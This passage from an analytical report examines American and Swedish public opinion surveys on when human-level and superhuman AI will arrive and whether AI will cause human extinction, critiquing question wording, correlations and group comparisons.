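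YouGov's second April poll is good evidence that people weren't simply reporting probabilities. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more probable than extinction from any cause, so if concern meant probability, the second figure should have been no higher than the first. YouGov attributes the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than the general event it belongs to. Alternatively, naming a weapon may make the outcome more frightening without making it seem more likely.

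Concern also varied more with age than beliefs about likelihood did. In that poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction from any cause, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of 33 points. The gap was 17 points when YouGov asked whether extinction was likely within a decade (30% against 13%), and it narrowed for longer periods. A researcher who used concern to measure beliefs about likelihood would therefore overstate how much those beliefs differ between young and old.

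Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood and worry in separate questions. The question about worry asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. The June figures were similar.

People can consider a risk serious when asked about it and not think about it otherwise, so the low level of daily worry doesn't show that YouGov's 46% were insincere. Elsey and Moss didn't ask how much people worried about other things, so it's unclear whether 28% worrying at least a fair amount is low for a public issue. Their question measured worry rather than perceived likelihood, but it covered every kind of harm from AI, including job losses, so the answers don't show how much people worried about extinction in particular.

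*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a more recent poll of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI, only about 2% did both. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely and 5% of everyone else, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter treated it as a top issue.

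Pollsters still use the ambiguous word "concerned". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) led with the finding that 73% of Americans were "concerned" about a potential threat to human survival. Answers like this could correlate with early arrival estimates only because anxious people also expect rapid change, even if people with early and late estimates gave extinction the same probability.

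### How the answers were related

Elsey and Moss calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of AI questions in the poll, including the correlation between expecting superhuman AI and expecting extinction. They published the results only as a chart, and their text doesn't mention that pair. This correlation would be the most direct measure in any of Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls of whether people who expect superhuman AI also tend to expect extinction. Even a clearly positive correlation would need careful interpretation, because both questions used a scale of likelihood and some people lean towards "likely" whatever the subject.

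Elsey and Moss also ran regressions, which estimate how one answer varies with another while holding the rest constant. Each model included several attitudes to AI along with age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. The models treated the answers on each attitude as ordered steps. Moving from "not at all" to "slightly likely" could have a larger effect than moving from "slightly" to "moderately", but every step had to have an effect in the same direction. To show the effect of one attitude, they varied it while keeping the others at the sample's median answer.

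In the model of daily worry, the strongest predictor was whether people expected AI to do more harm than good, followed by whether they expected extinction within 50 years and then whether they expected superhuman AI. People who expected net harm, worried more or thought extinction more likely also tended to support a pause in AI research. Only the expected balance of good and harm reliably predicted support for regulation.

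It would be a mistake to infer from the order of predictors that expecting superhuman AI has little to do with expecting extinction. The regression holds extinction estimates constant, so if the prospect of superhuman AI worries people *because* they think it could kill everyone, the model credits that worry to the extinction estimate. With only these two predictors and everything measured in standard deviations, the coefficient on expecting superhuman AI would be:

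coefficient = (r(S,W) − r(S,E) × r(E,W)) / (1 − r(S,E)²)

Suppose expecting superhuman AI has a correlation of 0.4 with expecting extinction and 0.2 with worry, while expecting extinction has a correlation of 0.5 with worry. In a regression that predicts worry from both expectations, the coefficient for expecting superhuman AI is then zero, even though the two expectations are linked. It would also be zero if expecting superhuman AI were unrelated to either worry or expecting extinction, so the coefficient can't show whether the expectations are linked. These correlations are invented, and the real models had more predictors, but the problem is the same. A regression with the extinction estimate as the outcome would have been more useful here, but the ones Elsey and Moss describe predict worry, support for a pause and support for regulation.

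Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations for the strength of net harm as a predictor. The first is that job losses and social disruption are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on them more because they feel they could do something about them. The second is that the question works as a catch-all for everything people dislike about AI. A survey of about 5,600 adults that Rethink Priorities ran in early 2025 gives some support to the second explanation. Worry about AI, agreement that AI poses significant danger, and concern about matters such as biased algorithms and privacy were all positively correlated. If one general attitude to AI influences many answers, it could also raise extinction estimates, whatever a person thinks about superhuman AI.

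### Age, sex and support for a pause

Older adults were considerably more doubtful than younger ones that AI would surpass people, and less inclined to think extinction by AI at all likely. The two expectations therefore go together across age groups, as they did in the comparison of the Public First and YouGov polls, but here both answers come from one sample. This is still a difference between groups, however, and the pairwise correlations in Elsey and Moss's chart don't control for age, so some of any positive correlation there will reflect this age difference.

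The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause in AI research, even though they thought it less likely than younger respondents did that AI would become superhuman or cause extinction. Perhaps they were more worried about other harms, or more cautious about new technology.

Women were more likely than men to doubt that AI would become superhuman, but also more likely to favour a pause. Men opposed a pause at about one and a half times the rate of women, and were more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. This is the opposite of the pattern we would see if the group that more often expected superhuman AI also saw AI as more dangerous. Support for a pause is therefore a poor proxy for people's estimates of when superhuman AI will arrive or whether it will cause extinction.

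An estimated 6% of Republicans picked AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, compared with 3% of Democrats. Elsey and Moss note that far more Democrats chose climate change, and that some Republicans seem to have chosen AI instead. The two parties could therefore differ on this question even if they thought AI was equally likely to cause extinction.

### Percentages in June 2023

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI researchers and executives signed it. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults about the statement, adjusting the results as it had in April. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

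The poll also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% put the chance at exactly zero. In a later reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities said that around 30% had answered between 0% and 4%.

The mean and median differ because the answers are lopsided. They can't go below zero, and many sit just above it, while a minority are very high. Ten invented answers reproduce the pattern:

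0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 88%

The mean of the ten answers is 26%, the median is 15%, and the most common answer is 1%. Three of the ten are below 5%. If the last person had said 98% instead of 88%, the mean would rise to 27% and the median would stay the same. The median better describes the view of the American in the middle, while the mean also reflects how high the most pessimistic answers are.

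A few very high extinction estimates could distort a comparison with arrival estimates. If a few people who answered 90% happened to expect human-level AI soon, they could raise the average extinction estimate among everyone who expected it soon, even if most of that group answered much like everyone else. The Spearman method limits their influence by ranking the answers.

In June, half the public gave at least a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, while in the other poll only 22% called extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. The June deadline was 27 years later, but the answers probably differ mainly because many people wouldn't call a 15% or 20% chance "moderately likely". Rethink Priorities warns that people who answer in percentages may not grasp exactly what they imply, and that different wording or answer options could change the results considerably. The June poll also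 showed people a statement that treats extinction as a serious risk, which may have raised their estimates if they read it first.

Rethink Priorities withheld the results of three further AI questions in the June survey and published no results about when human-level AI will arrive. The June results give more detail on extinction estimates than the April ones but don't show how those estimates relate to expectations about timing.

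### Why some people rejected the CAIS statement

For the third survey, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new respondents, asked whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, and had them explain their answers in their own words. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several. The researchers did not weight the results to match the population.

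| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) mistakenly gives the share who thought AI was not yet a threat as 7.9%. In the full results, 7.9% is the share who said *both* that AI was not yet a threat and that other priorities mattered more. The share who said AI was not yet a threat, with or without another reason, was 21.6%, or about 74 people.

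These answers are rare direct evidence of people using timing to judge risk. One person wrote that any such risk was "years, decades, if not a century off". Another thought AI would not pose an extinction-level threat within the next century. A third couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably and concluded that "we're not close to this". A fourth recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and pointed out that 39 years had passed.

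The themes also help separate doubts about AI's arrival from doubts about its danger. People who say AI is not yet a threat, or is not capable of harm, mostly doubt that sufficiently powerful AI exists or is near. People who say humans will stay in control accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI may become powerful, but doubt that it would cause extinction. The first kind of doubt was considerably more common, with 21.6% saying "not yet" and 8.8% mentioning control. This comparison leaves out the 23.4% who simply denied that AI would cause extinction, since they could have had either reason in mind.

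The 23.4% is a share of the people who disagreed with the statement, not of the public, and Rethink Priorities points out that others may doubt extinction without giving that as their reason for disagreeing. The 13% who answered zero in June are a better measure of outright disbelief.

The "not yet" answers are weaker evidence of a link between arrival and extinction estimates than they first appear, because the statement is about priorities. Someone may think AI has a 30% chance of eventually ending humanity and still say that nuclear war deserves attention first. For that person, a late arrival date makes the problem less urgent but doesn't lower the extinction estimate. Several people made this argument about climate change, and one of them expected it to finish humanity off "way way sooner" than AI. Age differences also suggest that priority and probability are separate. In June, people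 aged 18 to 24 disagreed with the statement more than any other age group, although in April younger adults had been more inclined to think extinction by AI possible.

Many people who gave "not yet" answers described the AI of 2023 as unimpressive and treated that as reason enough not to worry, without making any forecast. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people didn't explain this step, though some may have assumed that dangerous AI was far away or that governments would have time to respond. The researchers also acknowledge that stated reasons can be rationalisations. For example, a person who dislikes the statement's tone may cite timing because it sounds sensible.

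However, an open-ended question probably understates how many people would accept the argument from timing, since most respondents wrote only a sentence or two and nobody prompted them to mention it. In the Public First poll, only 9% of those who called extinction highly unlikely said that nobody would develop advanced AI within a hundred years, but that is a much stronger claim than that it won't happen soon.

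The explanations of people who agreed with the statement would have been a useful comparison. If people base their view of the risk on when they expect dangerous AI, many of those who agreed should have said it was close. But Rethink Priorities didn't sort these answers into themes, and observed that many just repeated that AI was a risk.

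## The Swedish survey of 2024

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, three sociologists at Umeå University, asked Swedes when AI would be able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and when it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Among people who gave a date for both, the dates had a correlation of 0.70, a kind of figure that the American surveys mostly lack. That correlation is strong for an opinion survey, but it is poor evidence that people who expect human-level AI soon see more danger in it.

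The researchers invited their random sample of Swedish adults to answer online and, after several reminders, posted a paper version to those who hadn't replied. The paper version should have brought in some people who rarely go online and never join internet panels. The survey ran from 24 June to 21 October 2024 and was completed by 1,026 people, a response rate of 25.4%.

Respondents first rated their own knowledge of AI. For each of six developments, they then said whether AI would or would not lead to it, and those who said it would chose one of six time bands. There was no "don't know" option, and between 77 and 89 people left each item blank or incomplete. Fors Connolly and colleagues give the results as percentages of everyone else:

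| Expected timing | Much higher unemployment | Much worse democracy | Much better living standards | Major medical advances | Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1–5 years | 8.4 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 6–10 years | 18.8 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 11–15 years | 7.9 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
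| 16–20 years | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Over 20 years | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Never | 59.1 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 17.4 | 71.6 | 66.1 |

Most Swedes expected AI to bring great benefits in medicine but doubted everything else on the list. Two years later, the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) similarly found that health care was one of the few areas where Swedes expected AI to improve matters, while they were pessimistic about unemployment, disinformation and elections.

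A choice between "will" and "will not" does not show how likely people think something is. Someone who sees a 30% chance of uncontrollable superintelligence should answer "will not", and so should someone who sees no chance.

### Superintelligence without human-level AI

28.4% of respondents expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans, and 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. At least 5% therefore expected uncontrollable superintelligence without expecting AI that could do every job. The true figure may be much higher, and would be about 24% if the two answers were unrelated.

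The two answers could be consistent, because "all types of jobs" is a very demanding standard that includes the work of plumbers, priests and nurses. A person could reasonably think that a machine might be far more intelligent than people and still be bad at comforting the dying. But some respondents may not have compared their answers, which seem inconsistent because a machine that intelligent ought to be able to do people's jobs.

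AI researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on this kind of wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that they could fully automate every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, highlights this 69-year gap. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their question resembles the one about occupations and may have made their respondents more sceptical.

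But the word "all" may not be the whole explanation. SOM-institutet's *Svensk AI-opinion 2023* (2026) reports yearly surveys of random samples of Swedes by a research centre at the University of Gothenburg. In 2024, only 16% expected jobs like their own to be done mainly by robots or AI in the next ten years. So doubt about machines taking over work was common even when people considered only jobs like their own. But respondents were asked who will do the work, not who could, and they may expect employers or customers to keep preferring humans.

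The superintelligence question combined two claims: that superintelligent machines will arrive, and that they will not stay under control. Anyone who expected only the first had to answer "will not", so the share who expected superintelligence of any kind is probably above 33.9%. This makes the low figure for human-level AI seem even more likely to be an effect of wording.

The question is the closest the survey comes to an extinction estimate, but uncontrollable superintelligence is also not the same as extinction. Machines could escape human control and leave most people alive. AI could also cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent, and many Swedes seem to see dangers that the question doesn't cover. In 2024, 57% told SOM-institutet that the statement "AI is a threat to humanity" was completely or partly right. SOM-institutet (2025) collected those answers between 16 September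 and 30 December, overlapping with the Umeå survey by about five weeks. If both samples represent the same public, at least 23% of Swedes thought AI was a threat to humanity without expecting uncontrollable superintelligence. Much of this agreement may be mild. In 2025, 54% called the statement completely or partly right, but only 13% called it completely right.

### "Never" as an answer about timing

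Fors Connolly and colleagues treat the answer that human-level AI will "never" come as a view about timing rather than a missing answer, and place it after the latest time band. They point out that percentages calculated only among believers would make comparisons between developments misleading, because belief varied so much from one development to another.

The median answer for when AI will be able to do all jobs was "never" among all respondents, but 11 to 15 years among the 28% who expected it to happen. Of that group, 46% chose ten years or less. The paper's abstract describes such AI as "projected beyond 20 years", a band that only 5.4% of respondents chose.

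The Sentience Institute's medians of two and five years leave out people who answered "never", so comparing them with the Swedish median of "never" would exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

How many people say "never" also depends on how the question is asked. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports two questions about sentient AI put to the same 1,169 Americans in spring 2023. When respondents were asked to guess the number of years until it arrives, or answer "already" or "never", 10.0% said never. When they were asked whether AI could ever be sentient, and could answer "not sure", 23.8% said it could not and 38.0% weren't sure. At least roughly one in seven therefore ruled out sentient AI in one answer and accepted it in the other. The Swedish survey asked the yes-or-no question first, which probably produced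 more "never" answers than a single question about dates would have.

Another approach is to ask people how likely it is that a development will never happen. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will have experiences of its own, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that it never would, and the median AI researcher gave 10%. Percentages like these record doubts that a yes-or-no question hides. In the Swedish survey, someone who thought human-level AI was slightly more likely to be impossible than possible had to answer "will not", and was then not asked when it might arrive if that answer turned out to be wrong.

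Fors Connolly and colleagues seem to have excluded "never" answers from their correlations, although they include them in their percentages. They report a correlation of −0.119 between age and the date for AI doing all jobs, and don't mark it as statistically significant. A correlation of that size would be highly significant among 938 people, but falls just short among the 266 or so who expected AI to do all jobs. The correlation of 0.70 therefore covers at most 266 people, about a quarter of the sample, and fewer if some of them did not expect uncontrollable superintelligence.

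Including everyone, with "never" ranked after every date, could change the correlation drastically. If people who expected AI to do all jobs were no more likely than others to expect uncontrollable superintelligence, the Spearman correlation for the whole sample would be close to zero, even with a correlation of 0.70 among those who gave both dates. If everyone who expected AI to do all jobs also expected uncontrollable superintelligence, it would be nearly 0.9. The result depends almost entirely on how many people expected both, which the paper doesn't report.

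### What the correlation of 0.70 measures

Among people who gave both dates, those who expected AI to do all jobs sooner also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner. This doesn't show whether people with earlier dates for AI doing all jobs were more likely to expect uncontrollable superintelligence at all, because the calculation included only people who said it would happen.

The correlation does matter for questions with a deadline. If people who expect human-level AI soon also expect loss of control soon, they should give a higher chance of extinction by any fixed date, because more of the risk they expect falls before that date.

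Even as a link between dates, 0.70 needs a comparison. The dates for every pair of developments were positively correlated:

| | Unemployment | Democracy | Living standards | Medicine | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.59 | | | | |
| Living standards | 0.59 | 0.37 | | | |
| Medicine | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 | | |
| All jobs | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.43 | |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

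Excluding the pair of interest, the correlations average 0.48, and the lowest is 0.37. People who expected uncontrollable superintelligence soon also tended to expect much better living standards soon, with a correlation of 0.53. It is hard to think of a theory of AI that would predict both at the same time. More likely, some people expect everything from AI early and others expect everything late, or respondents tend to choose the early or late options on a list.

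The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the 0.70 such a habit could produce. Suppose each date reflects one general leaning towards "soon" or "late", plus variation peculiar to that question. Then, for any two of the other developments, X and Y:

r(jobs, superintelligence) = r(jobs, X) × r(superintelligence, Y) / r(X, Y)

With unemployment as X and democracy as Y, this gives 0.41 × 0.56 / 0.59, or 0.39. The twelve possible choices of X and Y give predictions from 0.37 to 0.86, with an average of 0.50, and only one is above 0.70. A general leaning could therefore produce most of the correlation, but probably not all of it. The estimate is crude because each correlation in the table comes from a different set of people.

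The order of the questions doesn't seem to explain the remainder. The questions on jobs and superintelligence came last, one after the other, so people might have repeated their previous answer. But the other four pairs of neighbouring questions have an average correlation of 0.49, hardly more than the 0.48 for pairs that were further apart.

Consistency is a better explanation. Anyone who thinks superintelligence requires human-level AI should not expect superintelligence to arrive first. If people chose time bands for AI doing all jobs in the same proportions as the Swedes, then picked a band for superintelligence at random from that band and the later ones, the two dates would have a correlation of about 0.6, even though these people had no opinion about the length of the gap. The totals suggest that many Swedes expected the developments in this order, since 46% of those who expected AI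 to do all jobs chose ten years or less, compared with 28% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

So the correlation probably combines a general leaning with a sensible view about which development comes first. It does not show whether people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely than others to expect loss of control at all. The researchers could answer that from the data they already have, by publishing the share who expect uncontrollable superintelligence among those who chose each time band for human-level AI and among those who chose "never".

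### Optimists, ambivalents and sceptics

Fors Connolly and colleagues also used latent class analysis to look for types of respondent. This method assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of saying "will" to each question. Within a group, answers to different questions are assumed to be independent, so any correlation between answers comes from differences between groups. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce how often each of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no answers occurs.

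The researchers fitted models with two to five groups. One standard measure of fit favoured three groups and another favoured four, and they chose three as the simpler and easier to interpret. The percentages below are each group's estimated probability of expecting each development:

| | Optimists | Ambivalents | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 46.7% | 42.2% | 11.2% |
| Medical advances | 96% | 81% | 33% |
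| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Higher unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Worse democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | about 10% |

The paper doesn't state the sceptics' figure for superintelligence, but the other groups' figures and the overall 33.9% imply roughly one in ten.

The model would almost certainly class someone who expects medical advances and better living standards but none of the three harms as an optimist. In the model, an optimist has about a 35% chance of giving that combination of answers, an ambivalent has less than 1%, and a sceptic has none. People with more mixed answers are harder to place. The method can also divide people into groups when their attitudes vary by degrees, so finding three groups does not show that people fall into three separate camps.

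Most people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence were ambivalents, who also tended to expect mass unemployment and damage to democracy. In the model, the correlation (phi) between expecting uncontrollable superintelligence and expecting either of these harms is about 0.3. Broad pessimism about AI could produce this pattern even if people had no particular view about how soon AI will match humans.

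The same model implies that people who expected better living standards were slightly less likely to expect uncontrollable superintelligence (a phi of about −0.1). Yet among people who expected both, the expected dates had a correlation of 0.53. A strong correlation between dates therefore doesn't show whether the same people expect both developments, and this also applies to human-level AI and loss of control.

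That question can't be answered from the groups either, because the researchers left human-level AI out of the analysis. They considered it a technical milestone that was neither good nor bad, unlike the other five developments. The 28.4% who expected AI to do all jobs could all be ambivalents, most of whom expected loss of control, or all be optimists, most of whom did not. Including human-level AI as a sixth item in the analysis would have shown which groups they belonged to.

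### Knowledge, age and work

People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (correlation 0.14). Knowledge of AI could therefore contribute to a link between dates and perceived risk, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in these dates. With around 318 people giving a date, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.25. Knowledge had almost no correlation with the date for AI doing all jobs (0.02).

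Age may explain part of the correlation between self-rated knowledge and later dates for superintelligence. Older respondents rated their knowledge lower (−0.31) and gave earlier dates (−0.19). Allowing for age reduces the correlation from 0.14 to about 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. This estimate assumes that age and knowledge are related in the same way among people who gave a date as in the whole sample.

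People's ratings of their own knowledge may also be inaccurate. Insight Intelligence's *Svenska folket och AI 2026* (2026), a report on a survey of 1,000 Swedes, warns that the 57% who said they knew a lot about what AI is don't necessarily know how it works.

Self-rated knowledge also did not clearly separate people who expected loss of control from those who did not. Compared with other respondents, those who claimed good knowledge had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but both groups mostly doubted that superintelligence would escape control. Optimists and ambivalents disagreed about loss of control, but the difference in their self-rated knowledge was not statistically significant. People with some post-secondary education, however, had 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents, although education did not correlate significantly with any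 of the dates.

The results for age may indicate a link in the opposite direction. Older people gave earlier dates for uncontrollable superintelligence, but they were somewhat more likely than younger people to be optimists rather than ambivalents, so a smaller share of them probably expected it at all. This evidence is weak because age had no significant overall effect on group membership. Still, the group that gives the earliest dates need not be the one most inclined to expect the outcome.

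SOM-institutet's 2025 survey gives another reason to distrust comparisons between groups. The same people were asked whether robots or AI would do most of the work in jobs like theirs within ten years, and whether AI was a threat to humanity. Both views were more common in lower-income households. In households with incomes up to 300,000 kronor a year, 22% expected machines to take over jobs like theirs and 61% thought AI was a threat, compared with 11% and 48% in households above 800,000 kronor. Age groups differed only on the jobs question. Among people under 30, 21% expected machines to take over, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over, but 57% of both groups thought AI was a threat. The gap on jobs was wider between occupations, at 29% of administrative and customer-service workers against 7% of health workers, yet almost equal shares of the two groups thought AI threatened humanity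 (57% and 58%).

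## Two American surveys of autumn 2025

Two American surveys, less than a month apart in autumn 2025, seem to give conflicting results on whether AI will ever surpass human intelligence. In one, 61% thought it likely that it never would, while in the other, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI. If both samples represent the same public, at least 28% of Americans would have given both answers. Both pollsters also asked about the end of humanity and broke down their results by age, sex, party and income, but neither published a crosstab of beliefs about AI surpassing humans against beliefs about the end of humanity.

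### Five predictions about AI

Yahoo/YouGov (2025), a poll that YouGov ran for Yahoo News from 23 to 27 October, asked 1,770 adults how likely five predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". These are the percentages:

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22 | 39 | 28 | 11 |
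| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22 | 42 | 26 | 10 |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 15 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25 | 38 | 27 | 10 |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20 | 34 | 32 | 14 |

In total, 63% thought loss of control was likely, and 53%, after rounding, thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The predictions have no dates, so the poll measures whether people expect AI to match or surpass humans, but not when.

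The prediction about surpassing humans is easy to misread. Android Central reported that most Americans in the poll thought AI would surpass ordinary people, but then listed the 61% who thought it likely that AI never would. Only 39% called that prediction unlikely, and they may not all have expected AI to surpass people, because the prediction also includes continued improvement in AI. Someone who thinks progress is about to stall should call it unlikely too.

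The prediction about "any intellectual task" is closer to describing human-level AI. At least 25% of respondents said that both this prediction and the "never surpass" prediction were likely, which is consistent if they expect machines to match people but not surpass them.

### Destruction by an AI that never surpasses people

Because 61% and 53% add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would destroy humanity. They make up at least a quarter of those who thought destruction likely. The overlap could be as high as 53%, so the correlation between the two answers (phi) could be anywhere from −0.75 to +0.85. If the answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 32%.

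The two answers don't have to contradict each other, because a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't need AI that is smarter than people. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Misuse is clearly a common worry, but the question was about harm in general, so there is no way to tell from it how many of the 14% had misuse in mind.

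Jerry Hildenbrand, who covered the poll in his Android Central column, holds roughly this combination of views. He wrote that he would have answered mostly as the majority did, although he thinks machines aren't intelligent at all. He expects scammers and people with an agenda to use AI to deceive everyone else until society becomes a dystopia. He compares humanity's fate to the dodo's, but a dystopia has survivors. Some respondents may likewise have taken "destroy humanity" to mean something less than extinction.

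People may also disagree about what surpassing human intelligence means. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* (2026), 44% said AI was already better than humans at answering questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. Someone who considers creativity essential to intelligence could expect AI to outdo people at military strategy and still say it will never surpass human intelligence.

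"Never surpass" is harder to reconcile with loss of control, which at least 24% called likely. Misuse doesn't reconcile them, because in the prediction humans lose control as a result of AI's intellectual advance. Someone could still believe both, since people often fail to control others who are no cleverer than themselves, but probably few respondents reasoned this way.

Some respondents must have answered "likely" loosely. Just before making their predictions, they were asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, and 47% said mostly negative. At least 6% therefore thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative. Among people aged 30 to 44, 58% thought destruction likely and 44% expected a mostly negative effect, a gap of at least 14%.

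The most charitable explanation is that respondents often used "somewhat likely" to mean a real possibility, not a chance above 50%. Someone who saw a 60% chance that AI would never surpass humans and a 30% chance that it would destroy humanity could consistently call both "somewhat likely". Only 22% and 20% chose "very likely" for these two predictions, so possibly nobody chose it for both.

The lack of a "not sure" option may have added to the overlap. Asked about AI's effect on humanity, 13% said they weren't sure, but only about ten people skipped each prediction. Most people without an opinion must therefore have picked an answer, and "somewhat likely" was the most common answer to all five predictions. If that 13% chose it every time, they would account for nearly all of the 14% minimum.

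### Age groups and individuals

Yahoo/YouGov published each prediction's results by sex, age, race, party, income and vote. These tables hardly narrow the possible overlap, because in every group the shares for "never surpass" and "destroy humanity" add up to more than 100%. They do show an interesting pattern by age, with these percentages calling each prediction likely:

| Age | Never surpass | Any intellectual task | Beyond control | Destroy humanity |
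|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 65 | 61 | 55 | 45 |
| 30–44 | 57 | 64 | 64 | 58 |
| 45–64 | 59 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| 65 and over | 65 | 61 | 61 | 47 |

People aged 30 to 64 were less likely than the youngest and oldest adults to think AI would never surpass humans, and more likely to think it would destroy them. Across the four age groups, the correlation between the percentages holding these two views is −0.96. This looks like strong evidence that people who doubt AI will surpass humans also see less danger.

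It is almost no evidence of that. If the two answers were unrelated among people of the same age, the age differences would produce a phi of only about −0.01 in the whole sample. The correlation of −0.96 is much larger because averaging removes nearly all the disagreement between individuals, most of which is between people of the same age.

The pattern doesn't hold for other groups either. Men and women were equally likely to think AI would never surpass humans (61%), but 58% of women and 48% of men thought it would destroy humanity. Democrats and Republicans were also equally likely to think AI would never surpass humans (64%), but 48% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans thought it would destroy humanity. People with household incomes below $50,000 were 12 points less likely than those with $50,000 to $100,000 to think AI would never surpass humans, but the two groups were almost equally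 likely to think it would destroy humanity. A stronger expectation that AI will surpass people doesn't seem to explain why women and Republicans are more pessimistic.

### The Future of Life Institute's definitions

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked when advanced AI would arrive and tested what people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The firm recruited people by text message and from online panels. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points assumes an unweighted random sample, so the true margin is larger.

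The survey defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that can pursue complicated goals and match skilled human experts at many tasks. Its examples included running a research project without human guidance, treating patients, managing a company's strategy and teaching university courses. This standard is higher than GovAI's, which was based on the median human, but it leaves out the manual jobs that the Swedish question covered. The survey defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including the design of better AI.

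Respondents also read the names of companies working on each kind of AI, and read that proponents expected "enormous benefits" from superhuman AI while critics warned of "extreme risks". They then rated a list of benefits as reasons to develop it and a list of risks, including "potential extinction of humanity", as reasons not to. If the survey followed the order of the report, they gave dates only after these steps.

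The briefing presented both sides, but it probably made the possibility and dangers of superhuman AI more vivid than they would be in ordinary life. The results are best taken as the opinions of people who have just read a short introduction to the subject. This may partly explain why 67% expected superhuman AI in this survey, while most of the Yahoo sample thought AI would never surpass humans.

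The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) argues from the results that AI companies' plans conflict with what the public wants. It also says that, to the institute's knowledge, this was the first large public survey of attitudes to developing AI of this kind. But in 2018 GovAI had asked 2,000 Americans whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence.

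### Dates and the step to superhuman AI

Respondents could say that each kind of AI already existed, choose one of five time bands, or answer "never" or "not sure". The Future of Life Institute reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Both figures presumably include people who thought that kind of AI already existed. Very few answered "never" for either kind.

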